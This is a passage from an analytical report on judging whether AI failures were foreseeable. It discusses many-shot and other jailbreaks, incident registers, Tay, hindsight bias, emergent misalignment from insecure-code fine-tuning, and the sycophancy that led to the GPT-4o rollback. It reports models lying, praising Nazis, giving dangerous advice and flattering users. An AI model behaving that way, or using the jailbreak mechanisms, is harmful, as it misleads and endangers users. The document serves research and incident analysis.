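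Wei and colleagues had tested an attack called "poems", which worked on 12% of requests to both GPT-4 and Claude. A shared name is weak evidence that two attacks are the same, so before citing this result, an investigator would have to check whether the harmful request itself was in verse or the poems served some other purpose in the prompt.

Even a weak warning can justify a test that takes little effort, though a developer might object that this explanation was unproven. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis, and Wei and colleagues admitted that they could confirm them only indirectly because the companies kept their training methods private. Researchers still use this hypothesis to find attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, uses it to predict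 that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination.

The many-example prompt is harder to classify. Anil and colleagues describe it as an extension of attacks with a few examples, which other researchers had published in 2023. GPT-3 had also made it clear in 2020 that language models pick up patterns from examples in a prompt. But the attack on Claude 2.0 failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256, so a developer who had tried the short version would have had some reason to think the model was safe from this kind of attack.

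Such a developer could have noticed the danger by measuring probabilities instead of counting successes. Anil and colleagues found that the attack follows a power law:

average of −log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, n is the number of examples, and C, α and K are constants that depend on the model and the task. Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is zero. With one example, the left side is 8, so P is about 0.03%. With four examples, the left side is 4 and P is about 2%. A tester who tried a few dozen requests at that point might see no harmful answers. With 256 examples, the left side falls to 0.5 and P rises to about 61%. The trend is visible from the first few measurements, long before the attack works reliably.

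But Anil and colleagues were the ones who published this law for jailbreaks, so nobody can assume that earlier developers knew it. Developers did know that they were allowing much longer prompts. During 2023 the maximum length grew from about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a long essay, to as many as 10 million, enough for several novels. A company that makes this change has good reason to repeat its short-prompt tests at the new length, and using more examples would be an obvious test to include. On balance, the attack was a variant and its mechanism was knowable. The opposite view is also reasonable, since *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) calls the attack a "new vulnerability", and Anil and colleagues found that standard safety training only raised the number of examples an attacker needed.

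### Who files in the public registers

Several organisations keep public registers of AI failures and attacks. They differ in who adds the entries and how soon.

| Register | Who adds entries | When they appear | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Members of the public, with editors reviewing | Usually after press coverage | Failures that nobody reports |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that processes news articles | Around the time of the coverage | Failures outside the news |
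| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications | Volunteer security specialists | With each new edition | Differences between attacks under one heading |
| MITRE ATLAS | Staff of MITRE, a US nonprofit, and outside contributors | When they document a technique or case | Ordinary failures without an attacker |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Scientists at the US standards agency and co-authors | With each new edition | Attacks published since the last edition |
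| CVE numbers | Software companies and other authorised bodies | When the assigning body publishes a record | General weaknesses of language models |

The AI Incident Database took its inspiration from aviation, where reports of accidents and near misses have made flying safer. Airlines and crews supply many of those reports, but the AI database depends mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). By 2024 it held more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* credits 96 submitters by name, but *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had reported over 70% of the incidents. A failure's inclusion may therefore depend on whether one of a few people happened to read about it.

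*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) found that most full reports then awaiting review were one to two weeks old. Review is only the last part of the delay between a failure and its appearance in the database. A company may have known about a failure for months before a journalist did, and editors also add incidents from before the database existed. An investigator should therefore use the date of the original article rather than the date of the database entry.

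The OECD's monitor is faster, but some of its entries are not incidents in the usual sense. Its entry *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024), which has an AI-written summary, covers the announcement of Anil and colleagues' research. That announcement described a danger but had not itself hurt anyone. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that the monitor sometimes combines several events into one story, and that the AI Incident Database occasionally does something similar. The paper still treats either count as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported.

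*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented because the data depend on media coverage. A long list of incidents at OpenAI may partly reflect how many journalists write about OpenAI. An empty record for a small company working in another language is very weak evidence that its product was safe.

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, lists the most serious weaknesses under broad headings, with prompt injection first. ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques, based on real attacks. A new attack often fits under a heading that has existed for years. One online catalogue files Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) under OWASP's prompt injection heading and the ATLAS entry for jailbreaks, so either list could make the attack look older than it is. In a February paper, Maple and colleagues find OWASP's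 and NIST's categories too coarse to show which kind of manipulation caused a failure. An old heading is good evidence that the kind of harm was known, but showing that the mechanism was known requires a source that describes it.

A CVE number identifies one security flaw in a particular product, and its record usually names the affected versions. The number may be reserved long before the details are published, so the investigator needs the record's publication date. If the flaw is in software around a model, such as a tool that leaks files, a CVE record may settle whether the flaw was known when the model was released. Sycophancy will never be given a CVE number, and jailbreaks that work on many models seldom are.

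Software companies also share a standard, CVSS, for rating the severity of flaws, but jailbreaks have no equivalent. The lack of one caused trouble in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

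One part of the scale rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then would have been rated severe. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Whether a failure was foreseeable also depends on the date. The scale also rates how easy a technique is to obtain. If companies published these ratings with dates, investigators would have a much better record of how widely each jailbreak had spread.

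### RealHarm and the effect of press coverage

To build the RealHarm dataset, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (*RealHarm*, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and major news sites. They kept only text conversations with AI systems that had harmed, or could harm, the organisation running the system. They also required credible evidence and a public record of all or much of the exact conversation. Only 68 cases met these conditions.

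Misinformation was the most common problem, accounting for more than a third of cases. The researchers attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to other technical faults. The organisation changed nothing in 69% of cases and shut the system down in 12%. The main harm was damage to reputation in 87% of cases, legal liability in most of the rest, and financial loss in only two cases.

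Collecting incidents from the press could produce most of that 87% by itself. The dataset could include only incidents that were already public, and bad publicity damages reputations. Suppose companies suffer 100 embarrassing failures and 100 costly ones, and the public hears about 40 of the embarrassing ones and 6 of the costly ones. Then 40 of the 46 public failures, or 87%, are embarrassing, even though both kinds are equally common. Requiring a published conversation strengthens the effect, because users share screenshots of a chatbot swearing more readily than companies publish the records behind a refund.

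Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge the bias and advise against treating RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark. They also counted only harm to the organisation, so the 87% does not include injuries to users who followed dangerous advice. The dataset is good evidence that particular failures had happened by early 2025, but it provides little evidence of how often they happened or which risks a developer should have put first.

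The team also checked whether ten moderation systems, which screen conversations for harmful content, would have caught the failures. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 12% of the harmful conversations. For comparison, the team gave GPT-4o definitions of ten kinds of failure, and it flagged 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless versions. The researchers had drawn up the ten kinds from the incidents themselves and were using recent tools on failures as old as 2016, so these results don't show that developers could have prevented most of the incidents.

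### Tay, March 2016

One of the oldest cases in RealHarm is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it. Fortune (2016) reported that within 24 hours pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had drawn it into offensive conversations, and it was posting racist and sexist messages of its own. Microsoft shut Tay down. In the company's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), executive Peter Lee wrote that Microsoft had "prepared for many types of abuses of the system" but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack".

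Going by the statement, whether the failure was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Microsoft had foreseen that a public chatbot might post abuse, or it would not have prepared for abuse. No one could have known which users and messages would be involved.

The main dispute is over whether the mechanism was knowable before release. In general terms, hostile users fed abuse to a system that learned from its users. That risk follows almost directly from the design, and Motherboard pointed out that Twitter was already known for abusive language. A tester could have checked for it by having a few colleagues insult Tay for an afternoon. But Lee did not explain what the oversight was. If the attackers used an obscure feature that ordinary hostile testing would have missed, Microsoft has a better case that it could not have known the mechanism.

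Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot that had run in China since 2014. According to Santa Clara University, millions of people used it, and some coverage called it the kinder of the two. This was evidence in Microsoft's favour, but it came from a different public on different platforms, and it did not show how a chatbot would fare with Twitter users who wanted to make it misbehave.

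Foreseeability is much easier to show for any company with a later cut-off date. Newspapers around the world had described Tay's failure and how users caused it, so a developer who then let a chatbot learn from anonymous users without testing for the same failure could not claim to be surprised by the result.

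## Predictions made before the outcome and judgements made after it

Everyone who now judges Microsoft's decision to release Tay knows that it failed, and this knowledge can make the failure look almost inevitable. Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement, and the distortion can be large enough to reverse a verdict. An investigator can reduce it by keeping the outcome from the people who assess the evidence, or by relying on predictions recorded beforehand.

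### Experiments on hindsight

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the description, and others also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Fischhoff varied that sentence, so most of the second group were told a false outcome. He ran six versions of the experiment, with 80 to 100 students in each.

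Students who had not read an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who had read that the British won said the chance had been 57.2%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won said a Gurkha victory had been 38.4% likely, compared with 21.3% among those who had not read an ending. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than those who had not read an ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

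The ending also changed which facts the students thought were important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact as much more relevant than those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a forum post that was one of hundreds on the cut-off date can look like the decisive clue once its prediction has come true.

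Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. They still overrated its likelihood by 9.2 points, which was not a significant improvement. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Guessers who knew the outcome gave it a likelihood 8.7 points higher than guessers who didn't. Anyone who asks what a developer could have expected is also trying to estimate the views of people who did not know the outcome.

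Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The wider literature is more consistent. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If the judgements follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. With groups of equal size, that correlation corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the 2004 estimate.

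Even a modest shift matters if a verdict depends on whether a probability is above or below some threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford students and an invented case about a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris caught under the bridge could make the river flood. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge in time. Employing one would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%.

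One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and 6 of the 25 (24%) were in favour. A second group heard almost identical evidence as jurors, after the city had decided against an operator and the river had flooded a bakery. Of these 26 students, 15 (58%) found the city negligent. Both groups had seen a memorandum in which the city's own disaster commission described the danger and recommended considering an operator. Most committee members did not think this warning justified the expense, but most jurors thought the city should have acted on it.

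With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 59 percentage points. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. A trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame, but Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that this explains the result, because the jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a law article, distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that anyone who caused an accident was careless. A juror could estimate the chance of a flood correctly and still judge a city more harshly because the flood ruined a bakery. Correcting a juror's estimate of the probability therefore doesn't guarantee a fair verdict.

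### When the outcome is real evidence

Revising a risk estimate after an accident can be reasonable. *Hindsight Evidence*, from the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for not systematically considering what an outcome can show about the earlier risk. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a chatbot had a 2% or a 20% chance of a certain failure in its first month. The investigator's initial estimate is the average, 11%. If the failure then happens, the 20% figure becomes ten times as likely as the 2% figure, and the estimate should rise to about 18%.

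The investigator has learned something from the outcome about the real risk that the developer did not know on the cut-off date. Whether the developer should have estimated 2%, 11% or 20% depends on the evidence available then. The outcome can justify a search for evidence that the risk was high, such as a failed test, but it can't replace that evidence.

Fischhoff accepts that people can learn from outcomes but suspects that much of what they think they have learned is an illusion. His students supported whichever ending they had read, even if it was false.

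### Remedies for hindsight bias

Simple instructions do little to reduce hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski had a third group of 25 students hear the bridge case with a warning from the judge, who said that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. Of this group, 14 (56%) found the city negligent, almost the same share as without the warning. In earlier studies that Kamin and Rachlinski review, researchers also failed to remove the bias by urging people to try harder, rewarding unbiased answers or explaining the bias.

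Some researchers had more success when they asked people to write out the case for other outcomes. Participants in one study had to state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, and those in another had to list facts supporting each possible outcome. Both exercises reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that their instruction may have failed because it only encouraged jurors to imagine alternatives. But Guilbault and colleagues found that, across the literature, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not have smaller effects than other studies. Writing out the alternatives takes little time and may help, but an investigator shouldn't assume that it has removed the bias.

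For Galactica, Meta's science model, the exercise would mean listing the reasons its developers had on 15 November 2022 to expect a good reception. For example, the model named the right paper more often than ordinary search systems did, and the demo carried disclaimers. An investigator who can't think of any such reasons probably hasn't reconstructed the decision properly.

The more reliable remedy is to withhold the outcome. Two legal scholars, Wexler and Schopp, proposed splitting trials so that the jury decides whether the defendant was negligent before it learns what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but say it would be very hard to arrange. Jurors would also guess from the lawsuit itself that something had gone wrong.

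### Blinded assessment of an AI failure

An investigator outside a courtroom is freer to divide the work between people who know the outcome and people who don't. The first group collects what was public by the cut-off date. The second group reads that material and judges which failures the developer should have tested for.

The choice of papers in the file can easily reveal the outcome. If someone who knows that a model failed through prompt injection picks thirty papers and twenty are about prompt injection, the readers will guess what happened. The first group therefore needs an inclusion rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as every paper on language model safety from two named conferences and one named forum in the previous year. If the file is too long to read, a random sample is better than a selection by hand.

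The wording of a question can also reveal the outcome, as in "Could the developer have foreseen that the model would flatter its users?" The investigator could instead present ten possible failures, only one of which happened, and ask readers to rank them by how urgently each needed a test. A reader who ranked them at random would put the real failure in the top three 30% of the time, so if ten out of twelve readers put it there, that is good evidence that it stood out before the outcome was known. The other nine must be real warnings from the same period, described just as specifically, or the real failure will stand out for reasons unrelated to its urgency.

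Blinding works poorly for famous failures, because most people who know enough to judge the file will also know what happened. Specialists from a neighbouring field may not have heard about the failure, but they may also miss the importance of a technical result. Investigators of these failures therefore often have to rely on what people predicted at the time.

### What researchers expected to be unpredictable

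Some of the most useful early predictions were about how far a model's behaviour could be predicted. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues argued that developers can predict a large model's overall performance but not its particular abilities. Overall performance here means the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged over a broad range of writing. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more data and computing power, but developers cannot tell from the curve whether the next model will be able to write working code or what people will ask it to do. They concluded that the consequences of releasing such a model are hard to anticipate.

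In a dispute, a developer can cite this argument as evidence that, in February 2022, experts did not expect anyone to foresee particular failures. A critic can reply that the developer had been warned to expect surprises. The critic is right that general precautions were needed, such as releasing a model to a few users first, watching how it behaves and keeping the means to withdraw it, because these work without a list of expected failures. But a warning of unspecified surprises gives a developer no reason to run one particular test rather than another, so it can't show that the mechanism behind a particular failure was known.

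### Emergent misalignment

Laboratories check a test by running it on a negative control, a sample known not to contain what the test detects. A positive result means something is wrong with the test. A method for judging foreseeability needs the same check, using failures known to have been unforeseeable. Suppose a method labels as "foreseeable" 95% of the failures that were foreseeable, but also 90% of those that weren't. If an investigator initially thought there was a 50% chance that a failure was foreseeable, that label raises the chance only to 51%. If the method mislabels only 10% of the unforeseeable failures, the same label raises the chance to 90%.

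A good control is a failure that surprised specialists, with evidence from before they learned of it that they did not expect it. Emergent misalignment comes close to meeting this standard. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Evans described the experiment on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025). In each of the 6,000 examples, a user who seemed to be a novice asked for code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it.

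The model then behaved badly on questions that had nothing to do with code. When the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose Hitler and other leading Nazis. When they wrote that they were bored, it sometimes suggested taking a large number of sleeping pills. It also lied more. The rest of the time, it acted normally.

The insecure code itself seems to have caused the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or insecure code that they presented as educational. Evans (2025) says in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the preprint came out in February 2025. The blogger jeakwon writes in *Emergent Misalignment* that it appeared in *Nature* about a year later.

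Before publishing, the team asked people whether they could predict the result, without revealing that they had already found it. The respondents did not expect it. Evans described this survey in an 80,000 Hours interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded in June and July 2026. He also said he knew of no earlier theory or argument that had predicted such an effect.

The design avoids hindsight bias, because the respondents answered without knowing the outcome. But Evans called it "a little survey", and it is weak evidence unless readers know how many people responded, how the team chose them and exactly what it asked. Twenty colleagues of the researchers, for example, might share the same blind spots. The survey also measured what people expected when asked, so it is better evidence that the failure was not known than that a careful developer could not have discovered it.

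### Looking for earlier hints

To use the case as a control, an investigator has to search for earlier hints as thoroughly as they would for any other failure. Suppose that on 31 December 2024 a company launched a service that let customers fine-tune its chatbot. A customer trained the chatbot on flawed code, and it later told a bored user to take sleeping pills. It was already well known that chatbots could give dangerous advice. The investigator has to determine whether anyone could have foreseen that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour would make it behave badly in general.

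Earlier work contained several hints of the discovery. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* places it in a line of research on the limits of safety training that includes work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who had shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Anthropic researchers had already built the experiment's dataset of insecure code for an earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents*. In *Connecting the Dots*, another group that included Betley and Evans had trained a model on single pairs of numbers and found that it could sometimes state the rule connecting them, which was evidence that a model can learn something general from narrow examples.

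The closest hint came from the same team, which was studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They asked a model trained on insecure code to rate how well aligned it was, from 0 to 100, and it gave itself a much lower score than the original model gave itself. Betley wondered whether the model was really misaligned, since writing insecure code seemed too narrow to count. He then tried some open-ended questions. Evans was sceptical at first and thought the training might simply have broken the model. He told AXRP they had found the effect "in a way by accident". The self-rating result also became public only in early 2025, after the cut-off date.

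Some people in AI safety have since said that they always expected training to generalise in strange ways. That expectation was reasonable, but it has the same weakness as Ganguli and colleagues' warning of surprises. The details also differed from what many of them had expected. They had worried about models with alien, incomprehensible goals, but these models behaved more like cartoon villains.

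The mechanism was unknowable on 31 December 2024. The best case for calling the failure knowable is that the work on weakened refusals gave the company a reason to retest its chatbot after each customer's training, and a broad retest might have revealed the problem. But a test of refusals consists of harmful requests, and the worrying replies came in response to harmless questions. A tester would have had to ask a fine-tuned coding model about dinner parties many times and read the answers. That experiment was easy to run once someone had thought of it, much like heating a piece of the asbestos cement in *Doughty*, but nothing on record gave a developer a reason to try it. A method that would class the mechanism as knowable probably favours critics too much.

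This verdict is less certain than the one for HIV in 1982, when the science needed to find the cause barely existed. A single control is also a weak check because a method could pass it by luck. A better check would use ten or more surprising results, chosen from surveys taken before publication.

Later explanations make the result look more obvious than it was. Evans suggests that a model trained on insecure code has to change the character of the assistant it plays. A generally malicious assistant is a familiar type in the text the model learned from, whereas one who is kind except when writing Python code is very odd. People who hear this explanation may feel they would have predicted the result. Evans says researchers still lack a full explanation and, in particular, can't account for all the differences between models.

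The verdict changes for a company with a later cut-off date. After February 2025 the mechanism was public, and follow-up studies found it in other models and with other data, including harmful medical advice and wrong answers to maths questions. Evans said in mid-2026 that researchers had recently found some unintended misalignment in Anthropic's "helpful-only" models, which the company uses internally to measure dangerous abilities without safeguards. By then Anthropic had good reason to look for such an effect, because it had already reproduced emergent misalignment in its own research.

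Even a company that looked for the effect could have missed it. In the original study, the insecure code affected weaker models much less, so a test on a small model might have been reassuring. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, mostly because of differences in the length of the answers.

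Some remedies also hide the problem. Evans's group trained a model on recipes that were normal except for the fish and seafood dishes, which contained poisonous ingredients. When they asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when they asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A developer who knew about emergent misalignment could therefore test for it with hundreds of ordinary questions and still miss it.

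### Forecasts of AI progress

The survey on emergent misalignment covered one result, but forecasts of AI progress cover many and are dated, so anyone can compare them with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

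The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions with a $1 million reward for each. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

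Other forecasts were closer. The research group Epoch AI compared median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the best score was 82%. Because accuracy varied by ability, an investigator needs forecasts for the ability involved in the failure being investigated.

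People who score forecasts already know the outcomes, so hindsight can influence how they read a vague prediction. Todd graded his own informal predictions as well as his formal ones. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo likewise evaluates his own 2021 essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Numerical forecasts with deadlines leave much less room for generous readings. Someone other than the author should score a narrative essay, using rules they set before comparing it with events.

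People who underestimated what AI could do would also have underestimated some of the ways it would fail. An agent can't break into another company's computers until it is good at hacking, so anyone who expected that skill to arrive in 2028 would have expected the break-ins too late. Emergent misalignment from training on insecure code was also stronger in more capable models.

But other failures come from a lack of ability. Invented references became less common between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and someone who underestimated progress might have expected a smaller drop. Sycophancy depends partly on what people reward in training, and a forecast of mathematics scores is almost no help in predicting it. Todd's results therefore support only the conclusion that the dates people predicted for failures requiring advanced skills were probably too late. They don't show that people didn't imagine those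 failures.

A developer also can't rely on forecasts of slow progress once it has a finished model to test. In 2025 a company might reasonably have planned its safety work around the median prediction for Cybench, but not if its own model then scored 20 points higher before release. According to Todd, company leaders also predicted faster progress than most outsiders did, and their forecasts were more accurate. A chief executive who publicly predicted that AI would soon have a capability can hardly argue later that the capability came as a surprise, although investors' expectations may have influenced the prediction.

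Forecasts of failures would be far more useful here. A forecasting site could ask, for example, whether a large developer will withdraw a model within a year because it flattered its users. If 500 people had put the chance at 4% on the cut-off date, an investigator would have a probability for the Hand formula that hindsight could not change. But the method could never cover a failure that nobody had thought to ask about, such as emergent misalignment.

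### Asking a language model that doesn't know the outcome

A newer idea is to use a language model as the blinded reader. The investigator gives it the evidence available on the cut-off date and asks which failures to expect. A model can read thousands of papers in an afternoon, and the investigator can ask it the same question hundreds of times with small changes. To keep the outcome from it, the investigator can either use a model trained only on text from before the cut-off date or restrict a current model to consulting sources from before that date.

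Both can suffer from leakage, in which information from after the cut-off date reaches the model. Suppose someone asks a current model to imagine that it is 29 November 2022 and to list the likely failures of a new chatbot. If it answers that lawyers may file briefs with invented court decisions, that does not show foresight, because the model has read about *Mata v. Avianca* and the instruction to imagine an earlier date does not remove that knowledge. Fischhoff's students also had difficulty ignoring what they knew when he asked them to.

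A model can also sound out of date while still knowing about later events. Evans described to 80,000 Hours an experiment in which his group trained models to answer questions about birds using 19th-century names that are now rare. Some of the models then behaved as though they were living in that century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. They had learned about the modern world in earlier training, and training on a few bird names could not have erased that knowledge. An old-fashioned answer therefore does not prove that later knowledge had no influence on it.

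Restricting the sources doesn't fully solve the problem either. A search limited to early 2022 may still return text written later, such as a revised version of a paper, as with the hallucination survey by Ji and colleagues, or recent additions to an old web page. Even one line of later text can reveal what happened.

Even if every document that mentions the outcome is removed, the rest may contain enough clues for a model to recognise it. Evans's group trained a model on 90 harmless facts about an unnamed person, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified Hitler, but together they fitted only him, and the model began to answer as Hitler and to express his political views. About 70 facts were enough. Training a model on facts differs from giving it documents to read, but the experiment shows how well a model can combine small hints with what it already knows. A current model might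 recognise a famous failure from the company, the month and the type of product, even if no document describes it.

A model trained only on earlier text is the better choice in principle, because it has no later knowledge to combine with such hints. But its makers have to date billions of documents correctly. They also have to teach the model to answer questions, and any examples they use from a newer model may contain later facts.

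A stranger kind of leakage is possible if the two models are related. Evans's group had a model that preferred owls write number sequences, then trained a second model on them. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The effect was much stronger when both models came from the same original model. A date-limited model should be mostly safe from this if it is trained from scratch, but not if it is made by modifying a current model.

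Before relying on any such model, an investigator can test it for leakage with questions about unpredictable events after the cut-off date, such as the winners of close sports matches. If each question has four possible answers, a model trained on no later material should get about 25% right. A score of 60% shows that its training data includes later material. A model could pass the sports questions and still have been trained on later reports of AI failures, so some of the questions should concern unpredictable details of AI news.

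The investigator should also ask for a fixed number of predictions. A list of a thousand possible failures will include nearly everything that later happened, so it will have high recall but very low precision. Ten ranked predictions are much easier to judge. Emergent misalignment is also a useful control. If a model supposedly limited to knowledge from 2024 or earlier ranks "training on insecure code makes a chatbot praise Nazis" among its top ten, leakage is a more likely explanation than foresight.

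If a model passes these checks and ranks the disputed failure highly, its answer is some evidence that the sources gave reason to expect that failure. The investigator should then find the passages that support the prediction and judge them directly. If the model misses the failure, that is only weak evidence that the developer could not have foreseen it, because specialists with access to the product could have noticed things that a model reading old papers would not.

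## Sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter them, and four days later it began withdrawing it. OpenAI wrote in its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), that the model had tried to please people by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Unlike Galactica's invented references, this failure mode already had a name, several published tests and a rule against it in OpenAI's own guidelines.

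The cut-off date is 24 April, the day the rollout started. At the most general level, the failure is a chatbot that agrees with users or flatters them when it shouldn't. The mechanism is training that rewards answers people approve of, and so favours pleasing answers over honest ones. The specific incident is this update, in which several changes together made GPT-4o much more sycophantic than the version it replaced.

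### Warnings and experiments from 2021 to 2023

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021), a blog post dated 21 September, compared training a model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company the child has inherited. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in interviews and trials, and may well pick a "Sycophant", who does whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Similarly, people who reward a model for answers they approve of may end up with a model that seeks approval. Cotra had much more powerful models in mind, such as a financial adviser that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look good. The post gave developers a reason to look for sycophancy, but it contained no experiment to show how common it was.

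In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published measurements of sycophancy. They gave models a short biography of an invented user with views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a question on which the user had an opinion. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, repeated the user's view more often. Base models, which have only been pretrained, also did this, and preference training did not remove the tendency.

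This last result did not hold for OpenAI's base models. The blogger nostalgebraist put the language-research questions to them in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). But some of the finished models built from them did clearly agree with users. The failed replication cast doubt on where sycophancy came from, but gave OpenAI little reason to think that its products were free of it.

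A Google DeepMind paper of August 2023, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, could have given OpenAI more comfort. In a footnote, Wei, Huang and colleagues (a different Wei from the jailbreak researcher) reported that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments. Their main results were less reassuring. Larger versions of Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions more often than smaller ones, and the models did so even more after instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests with good answers. The researchers also showed the tuned models 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion, but the models tended to agree when the user claimed to believe the sum. A short extra round of training on invented examples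 reduced the problem, and took six hours on 512 chips for the largest model.

Two months later, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five finished assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using realistic requests instead of invented biographies.

| What the user did | What the assistants did |
|---|---|
| Asked for feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, and said they liked, disliked or had written it | Gave more positive feedback if the user liked or had written the text, and more negative feedback if the user disliked it |
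| Replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Sometimes switched to a wrong answer; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure | Became less accurate, by up to 27% for Meta's LLaMA 2; GPT-4 held up best |
| Asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet | Often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked |

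After October 2023, OpenAI could no longer rely on the footnote about ChatGPT. Sharma's group also published its code and questions, so any developer could run the same tests on a new model.

### How training on approval produces agreement

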